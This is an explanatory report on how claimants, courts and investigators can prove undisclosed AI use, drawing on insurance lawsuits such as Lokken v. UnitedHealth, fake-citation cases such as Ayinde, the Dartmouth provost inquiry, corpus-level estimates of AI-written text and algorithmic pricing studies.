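# Proving Undisclosed AI Use When the Deployer Controls the Evidence

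## What has to be proved, and who holds the records

A deployer is a person or organisation that runs an AI system, whether or not it built the system. Its use of AI is undisclosed if it denies the use or has not revealed it to those affected. Disputes about what part an AI system played now arise in lawsuits over insurance, hiring, housing, immigration and criminal evidence. The deployer usually holds the software and the logs (automatic records of each request to a system, its response and the time), and employs the staff who could testify. Anyone who wants to prove the use must therefore rely largely on the deployer's records or manage without them.

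Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old man in Wisconsin, broke his leg and ankle in the spring of 2022. UnitedHealthcare, which ran his private Medicare plan, paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation and then stopped. His family paid for nearly a year of further care, until he died. In November 2023, his estate and other patients sued UnitedHealth Group in federal court in Minnesota, alleging that an algorithm called nH Predict had cut off the coverage. UnitedHealth's subsidiary naviHealth built the algorithm. *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands* (Potter, 2026) explains that it compares a new patient with about six million earlier ones to estimate how many days of care that patient should need.

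### Four claims in one accusation

The accusation that "an AI denied the care" contains four claims, and each needs its own evidence:

1. Possession: the insurer had an AI system of this kind.
2. Use: somebody ran it on Gene Lokken's case.
3. Influence: its output shaped the decision to stop paying, and did not merely assist a person who would have decided the same way.
4. Identity: the system was nH Predict, in a particular version, and not some other tool.

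A purchase contract proves only that the deployer had the AI system. Proving that the deployer used it requires a record or an inference tied to a specific file. Proving that the output influenced staff is harder still, because that depends on what they would have done without it.

UnitedHealth admits that it has nH Predict and that its staff use it. In UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants’ Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs’ Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026), its lawyers accept that care coordinators, who are mostly nurses and therapists, consult the tool for patients in skilled nursing facilities. The company maintains that coordinators can approve further care but only physicians can refuse it, and that physicians do so without relying on the tool. The lawyers also accept that coordinators use nH Predict to help set the dates on which they review whether a patient still qualifies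 for coverage. The parties disagree about whether the tool also helps to decide the outcome of those reviews.

The plaintiffs allege that naviHealth told staff to keep stays within 1% of the predicted length and disciplined those who didn't. Potter traces the 1% target to internal company documents. If the allegation is right, a physician's signature on a refusal is weak evidence that the forecast played no part. The better-known figure in the case, a "90% error rate", is less useful here. It comes from the complaint and refers to the share of appealed denials that were reversed, and only about 0.2% of patients appealed. Even a sound error rate would show only that the decisions were bad, not how they were made.

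UnitedHealth has tried to treat these claims as one. Sneath's *The Lokken v. UHC Discovery Battle* quotes its argument from August 2025: "Either nH Predict was used as Plaintiffs allege, or it was not." The words "as Plaintiffs allege" combine use and influence in a single yes-or-no question. A company that ran the tool on every file could truthfully answer no if a physician made every refusal independently. That same month, UnitedHealth asked the court to begin with evidence on whether nH Predict had replaced physicians in the named plaintiffs' cases and leave the rest for later. Magistrate Judge Shannon Elkins of the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota refused in the *Order on Motion to Amend Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2025).

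By September 2026 no court had decided whether anyone was denied care because of nH Predict. UnitedHealth again denied all liability in its *Second Amended Answer to Amended Complaint* (2026), filed on 4 September. The Minnesota court's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) gave the plaintiffs until 31 December 2026 to ask for class certification, which is permission to sue on behalf of everyone in the same position, and set trial for about December 2027. Those dates may have been pushed back, because on 1 September Elkins extended the plaintiffs' expert deadline and asked both sides to propose changes to the other deadlines (*Scheduling Order*, 2026).

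State Farm, an American home insurer, has taken a similar position in *Huskey v. State Farm*. Jacqueline Huskey and Riian Wynn, two Black policyholders, allege that Black customers face extra scrutiny because of the software State Farm uses to route claims and spot fraud. They rely on a 2021 survey of about 800 policyholders, in which White customers were nearly a third more likely to have a claim processed within a month and Black customers were 39% more likely to have to send additional paperwork. Cen, Ismael and Zheng (2026) report in *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof* that State Farm admitted to "almost two dozen computer-based, automated and/or rules-based tools" but insisted that employees handle each claim at their own discretion.

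That admission does not establish that State Farm used AI on Huskey's claim, because a rules-based tool need not be AI and a list of tools does not show which of them were used on the claim. The appeal to discretion could also prevent a class action. Under *Wal-Mart v. Dukes*, a 2011 Supreme Court decision, individual discretion is not enough to justify one, so if State Farm wins the point, its customers must sue one by one.

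A federal judge in Illinois let the case proceed in September 2023, finding the allegations plausible but not deciding whether they were true. The court limited the first phase of evidence-gathering to identifying the tools. That phase yielded about 14,700 pages but no data on individual claims. State Farm then asked to go straight to class certification, but in June 2025 the court refused and ordered a second phase, which was still under way in spring 2026. In this phase the plaintiffs are seeking each tool's inputs and outputs for each claim. Those records would settle whether State Farm used a tool on a claim, and would be strong evidence of whether the tool influenced how the claim was handled.

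### Evidence, burdens and standards

Direct evidence shows the disputed fact itself. A log entry showing that nH Predict ran on a patient's file would be direct evidence of use, and so would testimony from a coordinator who ran it. Circumstantial evidence is other facts from which a court can infer use. Elkins held in the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026) that documents from 2017 to 2019, before UnitedHealth adopted the tool, could be circumstantial evidence because they would let the plaintiffs compare practice before and after adoption. She cited a Senate report which found that UnitedHealth's denial rate for care after a hospital stay more than doubled after it began using naviHealth and nH Predict.

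A weakness of the comparison is that naviHealth took over the reviews for UnitedHealth and introduced its software on the same date, 1 July 2019. A jump in denials fits either an influential algorithm or a stricter contractor.

Two burdens determine which party is harmed by gaps in the evidence. The burden of production is the duty to put forward enough evidence for an issue to be considered. The burden of persuasion is the duty to convince the decision-maker, and the party who bears it loses if the decision-maker is not convinced. In an ordinary civil case the claimant starts with both, so a claimant with no evidence of AI use can lose before trial even if the deployer has proved nothing. Some legal rules shift a burden to the other side by presuming a fact.

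The standard of proof depends on the kind of proceeding. Civil courts generally ask whether a claim is more likely true than not, a standard known as the balance of probabilities or, in the United States, preponderance of the evidence. Criminal courts require the prosecution to prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt. Standards for regulators vary. Many need only a suspicion to open an inquiry and can then demand records, but to impose a penalty they commonly have to meet something close to the civil standard.

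Proof beyond reasonable doubt requires much stronger evidence than the civil standard. Suppose a judge initially sees a one in five chance that the deployer used AI, which is odds of 1 to 4. To meet the civil standard, the claimant needs evidence with a likelihood ratio above 4, meaning it is more than four times as probable if the deployer used AI as if it did not. Courts decline to put a figure on reasonable doubt, but a jury that wanted 95% certainty would need a ratio of 76 from the same starting point.

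Evidence that strong usually has to come from the deployer through disclosure (called discovery in the United States), in which parties are compelled to hand over evidence before trial. American federal courts allow discovery of material that is relevant to a claim or defence and proportionate to the needs of the case. The party requesting the material must first make some showing that it is relevant, and the party resisting must then show that it is irrelevant or too burdensome to produce.

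The *Lokken* plaintiffs did well under these rules. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota ordered UnitedHealth to hand over documents on how nH Predict works and whether its designers meant it to replace physicians' decisions, the internal AI Review Board's files on the tool, and performance and disciplinary records for the coordinators and medical directors who make care recommendations. Judge Elkins denied requests for the source code, the underlying data, the rules and the medical guidelines. She left for a later stage the question of whether nH Predict decides coverage.

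The plaintiffs' loss over inpatient rehabilitation facilities and long-term acute care hospitals matters more here than the source code. naviHealth reviews stays there too, but a company witness declared that it does not use nH Predict for them, and the plaintiffs had no evidence to the contrary. Elkins accepted this for the purposes of the motion and refused disclosure about the policies at those facilities.

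### The Catch-22 over access

Cen and colleagues find the same circular problem across AI litigation and call it a Catch-22. A claimant must justify access to evidence with facts that only access would supply, and the deployer need not open its records until the claimant has justified access. Deployers dispute that the claimant needs the material, for instance by saying that a human made the decision or that a general description of the system is enough. They also cite trade secrets, privacy and cost, which can block a request no matter how much the claimant needs the material. Cen and colleagues call the result the "privatization of proof".

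They built their collection from cases they already knew, a casebook on law and algorithms, and news reports, then followed citations in both directions and searched with AI-assisted legal research tools. They coded the resulting 13 entries, some of which cover several lawsuits, for ten recurring features. A collection made this way can show how the circle works but not how often claimants face it.

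Some of its own entries are counterexamples. In Idaho, a court ordered the state to reveal the whole formula behind a tool that set disabled people's care budgets. In Michigan, a judge rejected objections based on secrecy and cost in a suit over software that had wrongly accused thousands of people of benefit fraud. Neither deployer denied running its system. Michigan officials even argued that the software, not any person, was responsible for the penalties, the opposite of what UnitedHealth and State Farm say.

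The paper lists seven things that one side has and the other lacks: the model, the data, the documentation, the logs, expertise, computing power, and the infrastructure for running tests. The logs and documentation matter far more than the rest for proving use, because even a perfect copy of a model would show only what it does with a given input, not whether anyone gave it that input on the day in question.

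This also limits what can be concluded from Cen and colleagues' count of court rulings on TrueAllele, a program that estimates how strongly a mixed DNA sample points to a particular person. Prosecutors have relied on it in many criminal cases. Cen and colleagues identified 24 proceedings in which the defence sought its source code, and courts refused in 21 of them, under several different tests for admitting scientific evidence. The three exceptions are among the more recent cases, and in each the defence could point to errors that independent reviewers had found in comparable software. In *State v. Pickett*, a New Jersey case, the defence got past the Catch-22 by citing errors in FST, another DNA program, whose code could be audited only because a court had ordered its disclosure in an earlier case.

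Nobody in those 24 proceedings disputed that the laboratory had used TrueAllele. The defendants wanted to show that it was unreliable, so the count measures how hard it is to prove a defect. *Pickett* also raised the question of which version was used, because the version in that case was newer than every validation study the state had cited, and those studies could not show that it was reliable. But being denied the source code may matter little to someone trying to prove use. The *Lokken* plaintiffs were denied it and still won most of the records that could show what the staff did with the tool.

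### A test for access, and where it stops

Cen and colleagues propose a three-part test for judges ruling on these requests. The judge first compares what each side has under the seven headings. The request fails if the claimant can already prove the claim, or could not prove it even with everything the deployer has.

The judge then compares two ratios. The baseline is the least access that would let the claimant reproduce the elements of the legal claim. In a hiring case, that might be enough access to a ranking system to reproduce the imbalance in its results. The request passes if:

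(benefit of requested access ÷ its risk) ≥ (benefit of baseline access ÷ its risk)

Benefit means what the claimant would have to spend to get equivalent access another way. Risk means the deployer's possible loss, weighted by its likelihood. In an invented example, baseline access has a benefit of $200,000 and a risk of $50,000, which gives a ratio of 4. A request for the full source code, with a benefit of $600,000 and a risk of $300,000, fails because its ratio of 2 is lower than the baseline's. A request for baseline access always passes.

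Finally, the deployer may offer a substitute, such as review by a neutral expert or testing in a controlled environment. The substitute must serve the claimant's purpose equally well and not lower the ratio. A deployer that values secrecy most could accept an adverse inference, a conclusion against it for failing to produce the evidence.

The test makes sense when everyone agrees that a system ran. Both worked examples start there: a publisher has outputs from a known language model, and an employer defends a screening system that it admits using. If the deployer denies the use, the test's opening comparison assumes an answer to the disputed question. For the rehabilitation facilities in *Lokken*, the plaintiffs could prove their claim with UnitedHealth's own access only if the company's sworn denial is wrong, and they wanted the records to find out whether it is.

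The ratios also fail here. If the deployer hasn't admitted to using a system, there is nothing to query, and reproducing an outcome on a suspected system shows only that the system could have produced it. No one can put a price on getting the equivalent of a log elsewhere, because no amount of money can recreate the record of a past event. Sometimes even the deployer no longer has the record. In *Mehrara v. Canada*, immigration officials had routinely deleted the relevant spreadsheets every day.

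A judge could adapt the baseline and order the smallest set of records that would show whether any system was used on the file, such as a list of installed tools and the access history of a single case. The first phase of *Huskey*, from early 2024 to mid-2025, attempted to get the list of tools. By the end of it, the plaintiffs could name the tools but could not say which of them had processed a single claim.

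## Circumstantial evidence of AI use in a single case

A claimant who cannot get the logs has to argue from what the deployer produced and how it behaved when challenged. England's High Court of Justice faced this problem in *Frederick Ayinde v The London Borough of Haringey* (2025), after the grounds of Ayinde's housing claim against the council cited five cases nobody could find. His barrister, Sarah Forey, who was still a trainee, had written and signed the grounds. Two judges considered whether to begin contempt proceedings against her. She denied using AI, and they made no finding that she had.

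### The evidence in *Ayinde*

The five cases were the main clue. One of them, *El Gendi v Camden*, had the reference number of a real judgment about a charity's business rates. The judges also remarked on the "somewhat formulaic style of the prose" and the spelling "emphasized", which Forey spelled with an "s" in her correspondence. These clues are weaker, because a trainee can write formulaic prose without AI and plenty of British writers use "-ize" endings. The spelling matters only because it differed from her own habit.

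Haringey's solicitor first asked about the cases on 4 February 2025. A month later, Forey drafted a reply that called the faults "cosmetic errors" and declined to explain them. At a hearing on 3 April, she told Mr Justice Ritchie that she kept a box of photocopied cases and a list summarising them, and that she had dragged *El Gendi* from the list into the grounds. He rejected this explanation because *El Gendi* does not exist, so she could not have had a copy of it.

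Forey later told the High Court that she had never kept paper copies and had compiled the list from websites. She could not produce the list. She said that a senior member of her chambers had advised her on 22 April to delete it and use a recognised legal search engine, and that she had done so. The list was the document most likely to show where the cases came from.

She also disclosed that she had cited other non-existent cases in a County Court matter. The repetition makes a single clerical error hard to believe, but it does little to distinguish AI use from deliberate invention, since either could produce false citations more than once.

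### Why neither court needed to find AI use

Ritchie granted Haringey's request for a wasted costs order, which makes lawyers pay for costs caused by their improper, unreasonable or negligent conduct. He ordered Forey and the law centre that had instructed her to pay £2,000 each. He also wrote, "I am not in a position to determine whether she did use AI."

He had good reason to stop there, because Forey had given him an explanation but no formal evidence, and the emails between her and the law centre were still privileged. He could reject the source she named without knowing the real one, and he found only that the cases came from a source unknown to him. The order also didn't depend on where the cases came from, since putting fake cases into a court document without caring whether they exist is improper whatever their source. AI use mattered only to his reasoning on negligence. He thought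 it would have been negligent to take the text from an AI tool and not check it.

By the time the case reached the two judges of the Divisional Court, a panel of the High Court of Justice, the lawyers had waived privilege and Forey had made two witness statements. The judges saw two possible scenarios, both of which would be contempt. Either Forey had deliberately included fake citations, or she had used generative AI to compile the list or draft the grounds, which would make her signed denial untruthful. The judges therefore found the threshold for contempt proceedings met without deciding which had happened.

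The argument works only if it covers every serious possibility, and Forey had raised one that it missed. In her second statement, filed the evening before the hearing, she said she might have taken account of AI-generated summaries at the top of internet search results without realising what they were. If so, her denial would have been wrong but honest. This kind of contempt requires that the person knows the statement is false or does not honestly believe it, so neither branch of the court's reasoning covers an honest mistake.

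The judges set this possibility aside because nobody had produced evidence for it and her counsel had not directly advanced it. Her solicitors had searched the internet for the fake cases and found them only in Ritchie's judgment and in reports about it. That is good evidence that she did not copy them from a website, but weaker evidence against a search summary, because a search engine can generate a new summary for each query without leaving a page that can be found later.

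In effect, the court put the burden of producing evidence for this explanation on Forey. That was reasonable when the question was whether Forey *may* have committed contempt. At a contempt trial, the criminal standard of proof applies, and the accuser would have had to rule out honest indirect use if the evidence made it a real possibility.

Even so, the High Court of Justice did not start contempt proceedings against Forey. Its first reason was that a summary hearing could not easily settle several disputed facts. The judges also had questions about the people who had trained and supervised her that proceedings against her alone would not answer. She was extremely junior, and she already faced public criticism and a regulator's investigation. Finally, the judges mainly wanted lawyers to understand the consequences of unchecked AI research, and they warned that their leniency was not a precedent.

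The dispute over the facts then passed to the Bar Standards Board, which regulates barristers in England and Wales. Ritchie had already referred Forey to the Board, and Forey had also referred herself. The Divisional Court made its own referral and asked the Board to consider whether her accounts were truthful, how the list came to be deleted and whether anyone could still retrieve it. The court also referred the law centre's chief executive to the solicitors' regulator over his response to Haringey's letters.

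### Fake citations without AI

Other cases that the High Court of Justice described show the limits of fake citations as evidence of AI use. In *Al-Haroun*, which it heard alongside *Ayinde*, a claimant and his solicitor had relied on 45 citations, 18 of them to cases that did not exist. The claimant said he had found them using publicly available AI tools, legal search engines and online sources. His admission was direct evidence of AI use, which the citations alone could not provide. The solicitor had copied the research without checking it, so his own witness statement contained AI-generated citations, although nobody suggested he had used AI himself.

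In *Bandla*, a former solicitor cited 25 non-existent cases and denied using AI. Mr Justice Fordham struck out his appeal as an abuse of the court's process. As in *Ayinde*, the fake cases were enough to justify the penalty.

In *Olsen*, two appellants without lawyers had relied on a summary of a non-existent Court of Appeal case. They said their "extensive legal network" had supplied the summary. Its style suggested to Mr Justice Kerr that the author was a lawyer whose first language was not English, rather than AI. He decided against contempt proceedings because he doubted that a judge could be sure the appellants knew the summary was fake.

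People invented legal authorities before language models existed, so a citation to a nonexistent authority does not by itself prove the use of AI. Such cases are rare, but the High Court of Justice mentions a barrister, disbarred in 2008 after a prison sentence, who had deliberately caused another person to put a fake authority before a court.

### Putting odds on the inference

A simple rule shows how strong the inference is and which assumptions it depends on:

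posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

Prior odds are the odds of AI use before the new evidence, and posterior odds are the odds after it. English judges don't normally reason with these odds, and in *R v Adams* (1996) the Court of Appeal disapproved of inviting jurors to do so. The rule is still useful for checking an argument made in words.

In an example with invented numbers, one lawyer in four uses AI to draft filings, so the prior odds of AI use are 1 to 3. Fake citations appear in 1 of every 20 AI-drafted filings and in 1 of every 2,000 others. The likelihood ratio is 1/20 divided by 1/2,000, or 100. For a filing with a fake citation, the posterior odds of AI use are therefore 100 to 3, a probability of about 97%.

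That is far above the civil standard, but the figure of 1 in 2,000 is doing most of the work. It assumes that lawyers who don't use AI almost never file fake citations. Suppose instead that 10 in every 100 filings come from lawyers who rely unknowingly on somebody else's AI output, such as a search summary or a client's research, and that these contain fake citations just as often as filings by lawyers who use AI themselves. Or suppose that the lawyer belongs to a group with a known habit of inventing authorities, so that fakes appear in 1 in 100 of their filings even without AI. For 100,000 filings, the results are:

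| Assumption | Filings with fakes, lawyer used AI | Filings with fakes, lawyer did not | Probability that the lawyer used AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither alternative | 1,250 | about 38 | 97% |
| Indirect use | 1,250 | about 533 | 70% |
| Deliberate invention | 1,250 | 750 | 63% |
| Both alternatives | 1,250 | 1,150 | 52% |

When both alternatives are considered, the same five fake cases barely satisfy the balance of probabilities. Indirect use lowers the probability that *this lawyer* used AI to 70%, but raises the probability that AI produced the citations at some stage to about 98%. A court could therefore be confident that AI was involved, but not that a signed denial was a lie.

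The prior probability of AI use also matters. If only 1 lawyer in 100 used AI, the original likelihood ratio of 100 would give roughly even odds that this lawyer did. A judge therefore has to ask how common AI drafting was among similar lawyers at the time, or look for evidence about the particular lawyer, such as an AI subscription or earlier use.

A further clue changes the odds of AI use only if it adds new information. American spelling, formulaic prose and a fake case may all have come from one pasted paragraph, so giving each its full weight would count one event three times. None of them would help much to show who asked the AI for the paragraph.

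A denial usually counts slightly in the lawyer's favour, because nearly everyone who did not use AI will deny using it, while some of those who did will admit it. If half of the users would deny it, a denial halves the odds in the first example from 100:3 to 50:3, and the probability of AI use falls only from 97% to about 94%. A false explanation does not count in the lawyer's favour in this way, but a lawyer might give one to hide deliberate invention or carelessness as readily as to hide AI use.

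The method also catches only careless users. On these numbers, 19 out of 20 AI-drafted filings contain no fake citation, so a clean filing is almost no evidence that its author worked without AI. As models invent fewer cases and lawyers check citations more often, fewer AI-drafted documents will contain fake citations, as a share of the total.

### Arguing from human capacity

The volume of output may suggest AI use even when the output contains no telltale errors. If the people who supposedly made a set of decisions could not have done so in the hours they worked, something else must have done much of the work. This argument requires the number of decisions, the staff time available and an estimate of the minimum time needed to make a decision properly.

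The best-known example is PxDx ("procedure-to-diagnosis"), a system used by the American health insurer Cigna. PxDx checks whether the patient's diagnosis is one for which Cigna accepts the treatment. If it isn't, a company doctor can sign the refusal. In March 2023, the news organisation ProPublica reported from internal documents that Cigna's doctors had used this method to refuse more than 300,000 payment requests over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

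At 1.2 seconds each, 300,000 refusals take 100 hours. If a doctor needed even two minutes to open and consider each file, the refusals would take 10,000 hours, which is the full-time work of about 30 doctors over the two months. A bad estimate of reading speed can't explain a gap that large, so doctors who spent an average of 1.2 seconds on a refusal were not reading the patient's records.

A defendant can still dispute the figures used in the calculation. A timestamp may record when a doctor clicked "submit" rather than how long anyone spent on the file, and nurses or contractors may have reviewed the claims first. A doctor might also have considered a category of claims once and then signed the refusals in a batch. Staff lists and access records could test these explanations. ProPublica could publish the calculation only because it had obtained Cigna's own figures.

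In July 2023, patients sued Cigna in California federal court in *Kisting-Leung v. Cigna*. In March 2025, the judge dismissed part of the case and allowed the rest to proceed. Like the 2023 ruling in *Huskey*, that decision did not decide whether the allegations were true.

Even if the patients prove the 1.2-second review time, it would show automation but not AI. Cigna has acknowledged using PxDx and describes it as simple sorting technology that matches codes without AI or machine learning. A table of codes and a trained model are about equally likely to produce a review that fast, so the likelihood ratio between them is close to 1, and the speed barely changes the odds that Cigna used AI. Anyone alleging AI needs evidence that is more likely under one explanation than the other, such as documents about how engineers built the system, or identical codes that led to different results in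 a way no fixed table could produce.

Speed is stronger evidence of AI use when the output is original prose. If an official issues 40 decisions in an hour, each with 800 words of reasons fitted to a different person's circumstances, a code-matching table could not have produced the text, though templates or earlier drafts might account for it. An investigator could remove the standard wording, see how much individual reasoning remains, and check whether anyone had started the documents before that hour. If the reasons were heavily tailored and there were no earlier drafts, that would suggest a language model wrote them, rather than the official or an ordinary rules-based program.

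### Two inquiries into academic writing

Universities and research bodies face the same problem of proof, though their rules often require them to decide a different question. In a 2026 inquiry, Virginia Dignum, a professor of responsible AI at Umeå University in Sweden, faced allegations that her book *The AI Paradox* cited works that an AI had invented and showed other signs of AI use. Sweden's national committee on research misconduct dismissed the case, according to Retraction Watch's *Misconduct case dropped against AI expert after claims of AI use* (2026). Dignum denied that any references were fabricated and said she had made "ordinary editing mistakes".

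The allegations that Retraction Watch describes concern features of the published text. An editing mistake is a serious rival explanation for a faulty reference, and it can be tested. If such a mistake caused a wrong year or garbled title, there should be a real work that the author could plausibly have meant to cite. The test is imperfect because language models also combine real authors and titles into works that do not exist. Forey offered a similar explanation in *Ayinde* for citing *El Gendi*. She named a real case that she said she had meant to cite, but had to concede that it concerned a different part of the Housing Act.

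Swedish law defines research misconduct as fabrication, falsification or plagiarism, committed intentionally or through gross negligence. Using AI does not in itself meet this definition, so a researcher could admit to drafting a book with a chatbot and still not be guilty of misconduct. The dismissal cleared Dignum of misconduct but did not determine whether she had used AI, so it is not proof either way.

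The inquiry at Dartmouth College, in New Hampshire, examined AI use directly. It began with text detectors, programs that estimate whether a machine wrote a passage. In August 2026 the news outlet Semafor tested newspaper opinion columns, including one on AI cheating that Dartmouth's provost, Santiago Schnell, had written for the *Washington Post*. Palmer (2026), in *Dartmouth Provost Resigns Over AI Use*, reports that the detector Pangram flagged the column as at least 80% AI-generated. ABC News' *Dartmouth provost resigns following accusations he used artificial intelligence for writing* (2026) reports that the column was flagged as entirely AI-written.

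The student newspaper, The Dartmouth, followed with *Op-eds, academic articles by Provost Santiago Schnell flagged as ‘AI-written’* (2026). According to Palmer, Pangram rated nine of Schnell's articles from that year as 96% AI-written overall. ABC News reports that the students also tested work he had published before ChatGPT's release in 2022, and the detector classified it as human. That comparison matters more than the percentage because it counts against the possibility that the detector mistakes Schnell's natural style for a machine's, although it does not show how often such tools err.

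Schnell told The Dartmouth that AI made his writing more efficient but was no "substitute" for his own "intellectual judgment or authorship". He had also said he used ChatGPT to refine a few arguments in the *Post* column. The dispute was therefore mostly about how much AI had altered the work and whether he should have disclosed its use.

On 25 September, Dartmouth's president appointed a five-member committee chaired by the computer scientist and former provost David Kotz. The committee used no AI detector, and its report, Dartmouth College's *Review of Concerns Regarding AI Use by Provost Santiago Schnell* (2026), relies on records. The college had unusually good access to these, including the logs, because Schnell had used Claude, Anthropic's AI model, through a Dartmouth account.

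Those logs concerned a paper on chemical kinetics that Schnell had written alone. In them, he asked Claude to review the manuscript as a referee would, correct the text files and code, and revise a figure. The committee concluded that he had used Claude to edit the manuscript substantially, troubleshoot the code and generate figures, without the disclosure that the journal required. Schnell said that the publisher did not ask for disclosure before 2025 and that he had relied on author instructions from that time. The committee found that the publisher had required disclosure since at least 2023.

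The committee found a second breach of a publication's rules in the *Post* column. It also concluded that Schnell had not been forthcoming about his AI use and had fallen short of Dartmouth College's standards of conduct. The college measured his behaviour against publishers' rules and its own policies, but the committee did not follow the procedures for complaints under those policies or recommend discipline. The committee did not specify a standard of proof in its summary, but this hardly matters for the kinetics paper, because Schnell's own prompts would probably be enough to prove under any standard that he used AI.

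The committee's findings cover much less of Schnell's work than the detectors did. Schnell had published at least 30 pieces since arriving in July 2025. If co-authors and earlier drafts could not explain that output, it might support an argument that a full-time administrator could not have written so much without AI. The committee concentrated on pieces for which it had a publisher's policy, a missing or incomplete disclosure, and records indicating AI use. This was a sensible way to find provable breaches in a month, but it cannot confirm the 96% figure or show how many of the other pieces AI had shaped.

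Schnell resigned as provost before a planned no-confidence vote. Dartmouth College's president wrote in *An Update on the Provost Review* (2026) that Schnell's resignation was "his decision". Schnell's lawyer questioned the fairness of the process, according to IBTimes UK's *Ivy League Official Who Warned Against AI Cheating Resigns After Investigation* (2026). The resignation adds little to the evidence of AI use, because a provost facing that vote had reasons to resign regardless of what the logs contained.

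The committee had less evidence where Schnell controlled the records. He handed over his college laptop but not the logs of his personal AI accounts, and he did not meet the committee to discuss his writing. The college's logs still showed some of what he had done elsewhere. In one message to Claude, Schnell wrote that he had asked ChatGPT for a version of a response and wanted the two compared. Dartmouth College found that when he wrote to the journal on 6 October to correct the record, he disclosed ChatGPT but not Claude.

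## Statistical evidence from many outputs

Dartmouth's committee could disregard the text detectors because it had the college's logs. Outsiders seldom have logs, but they can often collect a deployer's outputs in bulk, such as published decisions, posted prices or replies from an online service. They can run statistical tests on those outputs without the deployer's cooperation, but it is difficult to apply the result to a single decision.

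### AI text in a document and in a corpus

Unlike a text detector, which classifies one document at a time, a corpus estimate gives the share of AI-written text in a large collection without identifying which documents contain it. *Monitoring AI-Modified Content at Scale* (Liang, Izzo and colleagues, 2024) proposed this approach and applied it to peer reviews of conference submissions.

It can be easier to estimate how much of a collection is AI-written than to identify the AI-written documents. Suppose, as an invented example, that "meticulous" appears in 1 of every 1,000 sentences that people write and in 30 of every 1,000 that a chatbot writes. If 390 of 100,000 new sentences contain the word, about 10% of the sentences must come from the chatbot, because 90,000 human sentences would supply 90 of the 390 and 10,000 chatbot sentences would supply the other 300. But the word does not reliably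 identify the chatbot's sentences, because it is missing from 9,700 of them and nearly a quarter of the sentences that contain it were written by people.

Liang and colleagues used every non-technical adjective instead of one word. They measured how often each appeared in reviews from before ChatGPT's release, and in reviews that they had a language model write. From these frequencies they calculated two probabilities for each new sentence x: P(x) if a person wrote it and Q(x) if AI did. They then found the AI share α that maximises

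Σ log[(1 − α)P(x) + αQ(x)]

which is the share that makes the whole collection most probable.

The method's estimates were off by at most 2.4 percentage points in tests on mixtures of human and AI reviews with a known AI share. Counting the reviews flagged by the best single-document detector tested gave errors of up to 11.2 points.

At ICLR, a large machine learning conference, the estimate rose from 1.6% of sentences before ChatGPT to 10.6% in the 2024 reviews. At NeurIPS it rose from 1.9% to 9.1%, and at the robotics conference CoRL from 2.4% to 6.5%. EMNLP, a conference on language processing, had the highest estimate, 16.9%, but no earlier reviews to compare it with. Reviews for the *Nature* group of journals showed no significant rise, which counts against the idea that scientists everywhere had changed their vocabulary. Almost nobody was writing reviews with AI before ChatGPT, yet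 the method still gave estimates of about 2% for that period, so an estimate of 2% for later reviews is not evidence of AI use.

The estimate barely changed when Liang and colleagues had ChatGPT correct only grammar and typing errors in human reviews, but it did include reviews that ChatGPT had expanded from a human outline. A high share is therefore evidence that people used AI to write, but not that AI formed the judgement. For example, an official could decide a case and then have a chatbot turn a few notes into a letter.

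An investigator could apply the same method to a public body's published decisions, using those from before 2022 as the human sample. If the body says its staff never use AI, an estimate of 17% would directly contradict that. The body could answer that it had adopted a new template or begun handling a different kind of case, so the investigator would want a similar body for comparison, as Liang and colleagues had with the *Nature* journals.

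None of this identifies which letters were AI-written, and detectors vary widely in how well they can do so. Yu, Luo and Madasu (2025), in *Is Your Paper Being Reviewed by an LLM?*, assembled 788,984 AI-written reviews with matching human ones and tested 18 detection methods on them. They found it difficult to tell whether an individual review was AI-written.

Commercial tools can do much better. Brian Jabarian and Alex Imas of the University of Chicago compared three of them with an open-source detector in 2025. Pangram, the detector that flagged the Dartmouth provost's column, had false positive and false negative rates near zero, even on short passages and on text that "humanizer" software had rewritten to escape detection. Older detectors often missed rewritten text. In 2023, Kalpesh Krishna and colleagues used a paraphrasing model to cut DetectGPT's detection rate from 70.3% to 4.6%,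 with its false positive rate held at 1%.

A flag from an unspecified detector is weak evidence that a document was written by AI. A court would need to know the tool and version, and how often that version wrongly flags human writing of the same kind. A vendor's average error rate for news articles may not hold for benefit decisions full of standard phrases.

### When German petrol stations changed their pricing

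Behaviour over time can also reveal a new system. Pricing software became widely available to German petrol stations in 2017, but the stations did not announce whether they had bought it. Firms rarely disclose their pricing technology, as Assad, Clark and colleagues point out in *Identifying Algorithmic Pricing Technology Adoption in Retail Gasoline Markets* (2022). But German stations must report their price changes to a federal monitoring unit, and researchers can get the data.

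The economists looked for markers of automated pricing, such as how many times a day a station changed its price, how large the changes were and how quickly it reacted to a rival. They tested each marker for a structural break, a date after which the marker behaves differently. The test in effect tries each possible date, compares the marker before and after it, and keeps the date with the largest difference. The threshold for significance must be stricter than usual because trying so many dates will produce some large differences by chance. The economists treated a station as an adopter when breaks in several markers fell close together.

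*Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2024) reports that most of the breaks came around the time the software spread. This timing is the best reason to think that the breaks reflect software, because changes of manager or local price wars would be scattered across the years. But an industry-wide change in 2017 unrelated to software could produce the same cluster.

The economists then estimated how adoption affected margins. A simple comparison could mislead, because a station might buy the software in response to local market changes that were already affecting its margin. They therefore used adoption by the brand's headquarters as an instrument, a factor that makes a station more likely to adopt for reasons unrelated to its own market. In the working paper, Assad reports that adoption raised margins by 9%, but only where a station had competitors. In markets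 with exactly two stations, margins did not change when one adopted and rose by 28% when both did. The size of the effect differs between drafts of the study.

Because margins were not among the markers, the economists did not assume the effect in order to find the adopters. But mislabelled stations still distort its size. Let *a* be the share of non-adopters that the method wrongly labels as adopters, and *b* the share of adopters that it misses. If these errors are unrelated to the instrument and to margins, the instrument-based estimate equals

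true effect ÷ (1 − a − b)

With 10% errors of each kind, a true effect of 8% would appear as 10%. Such random errors cannot create an effect where none exists, so the finding that margins rose is more reliable than the exact percentage.

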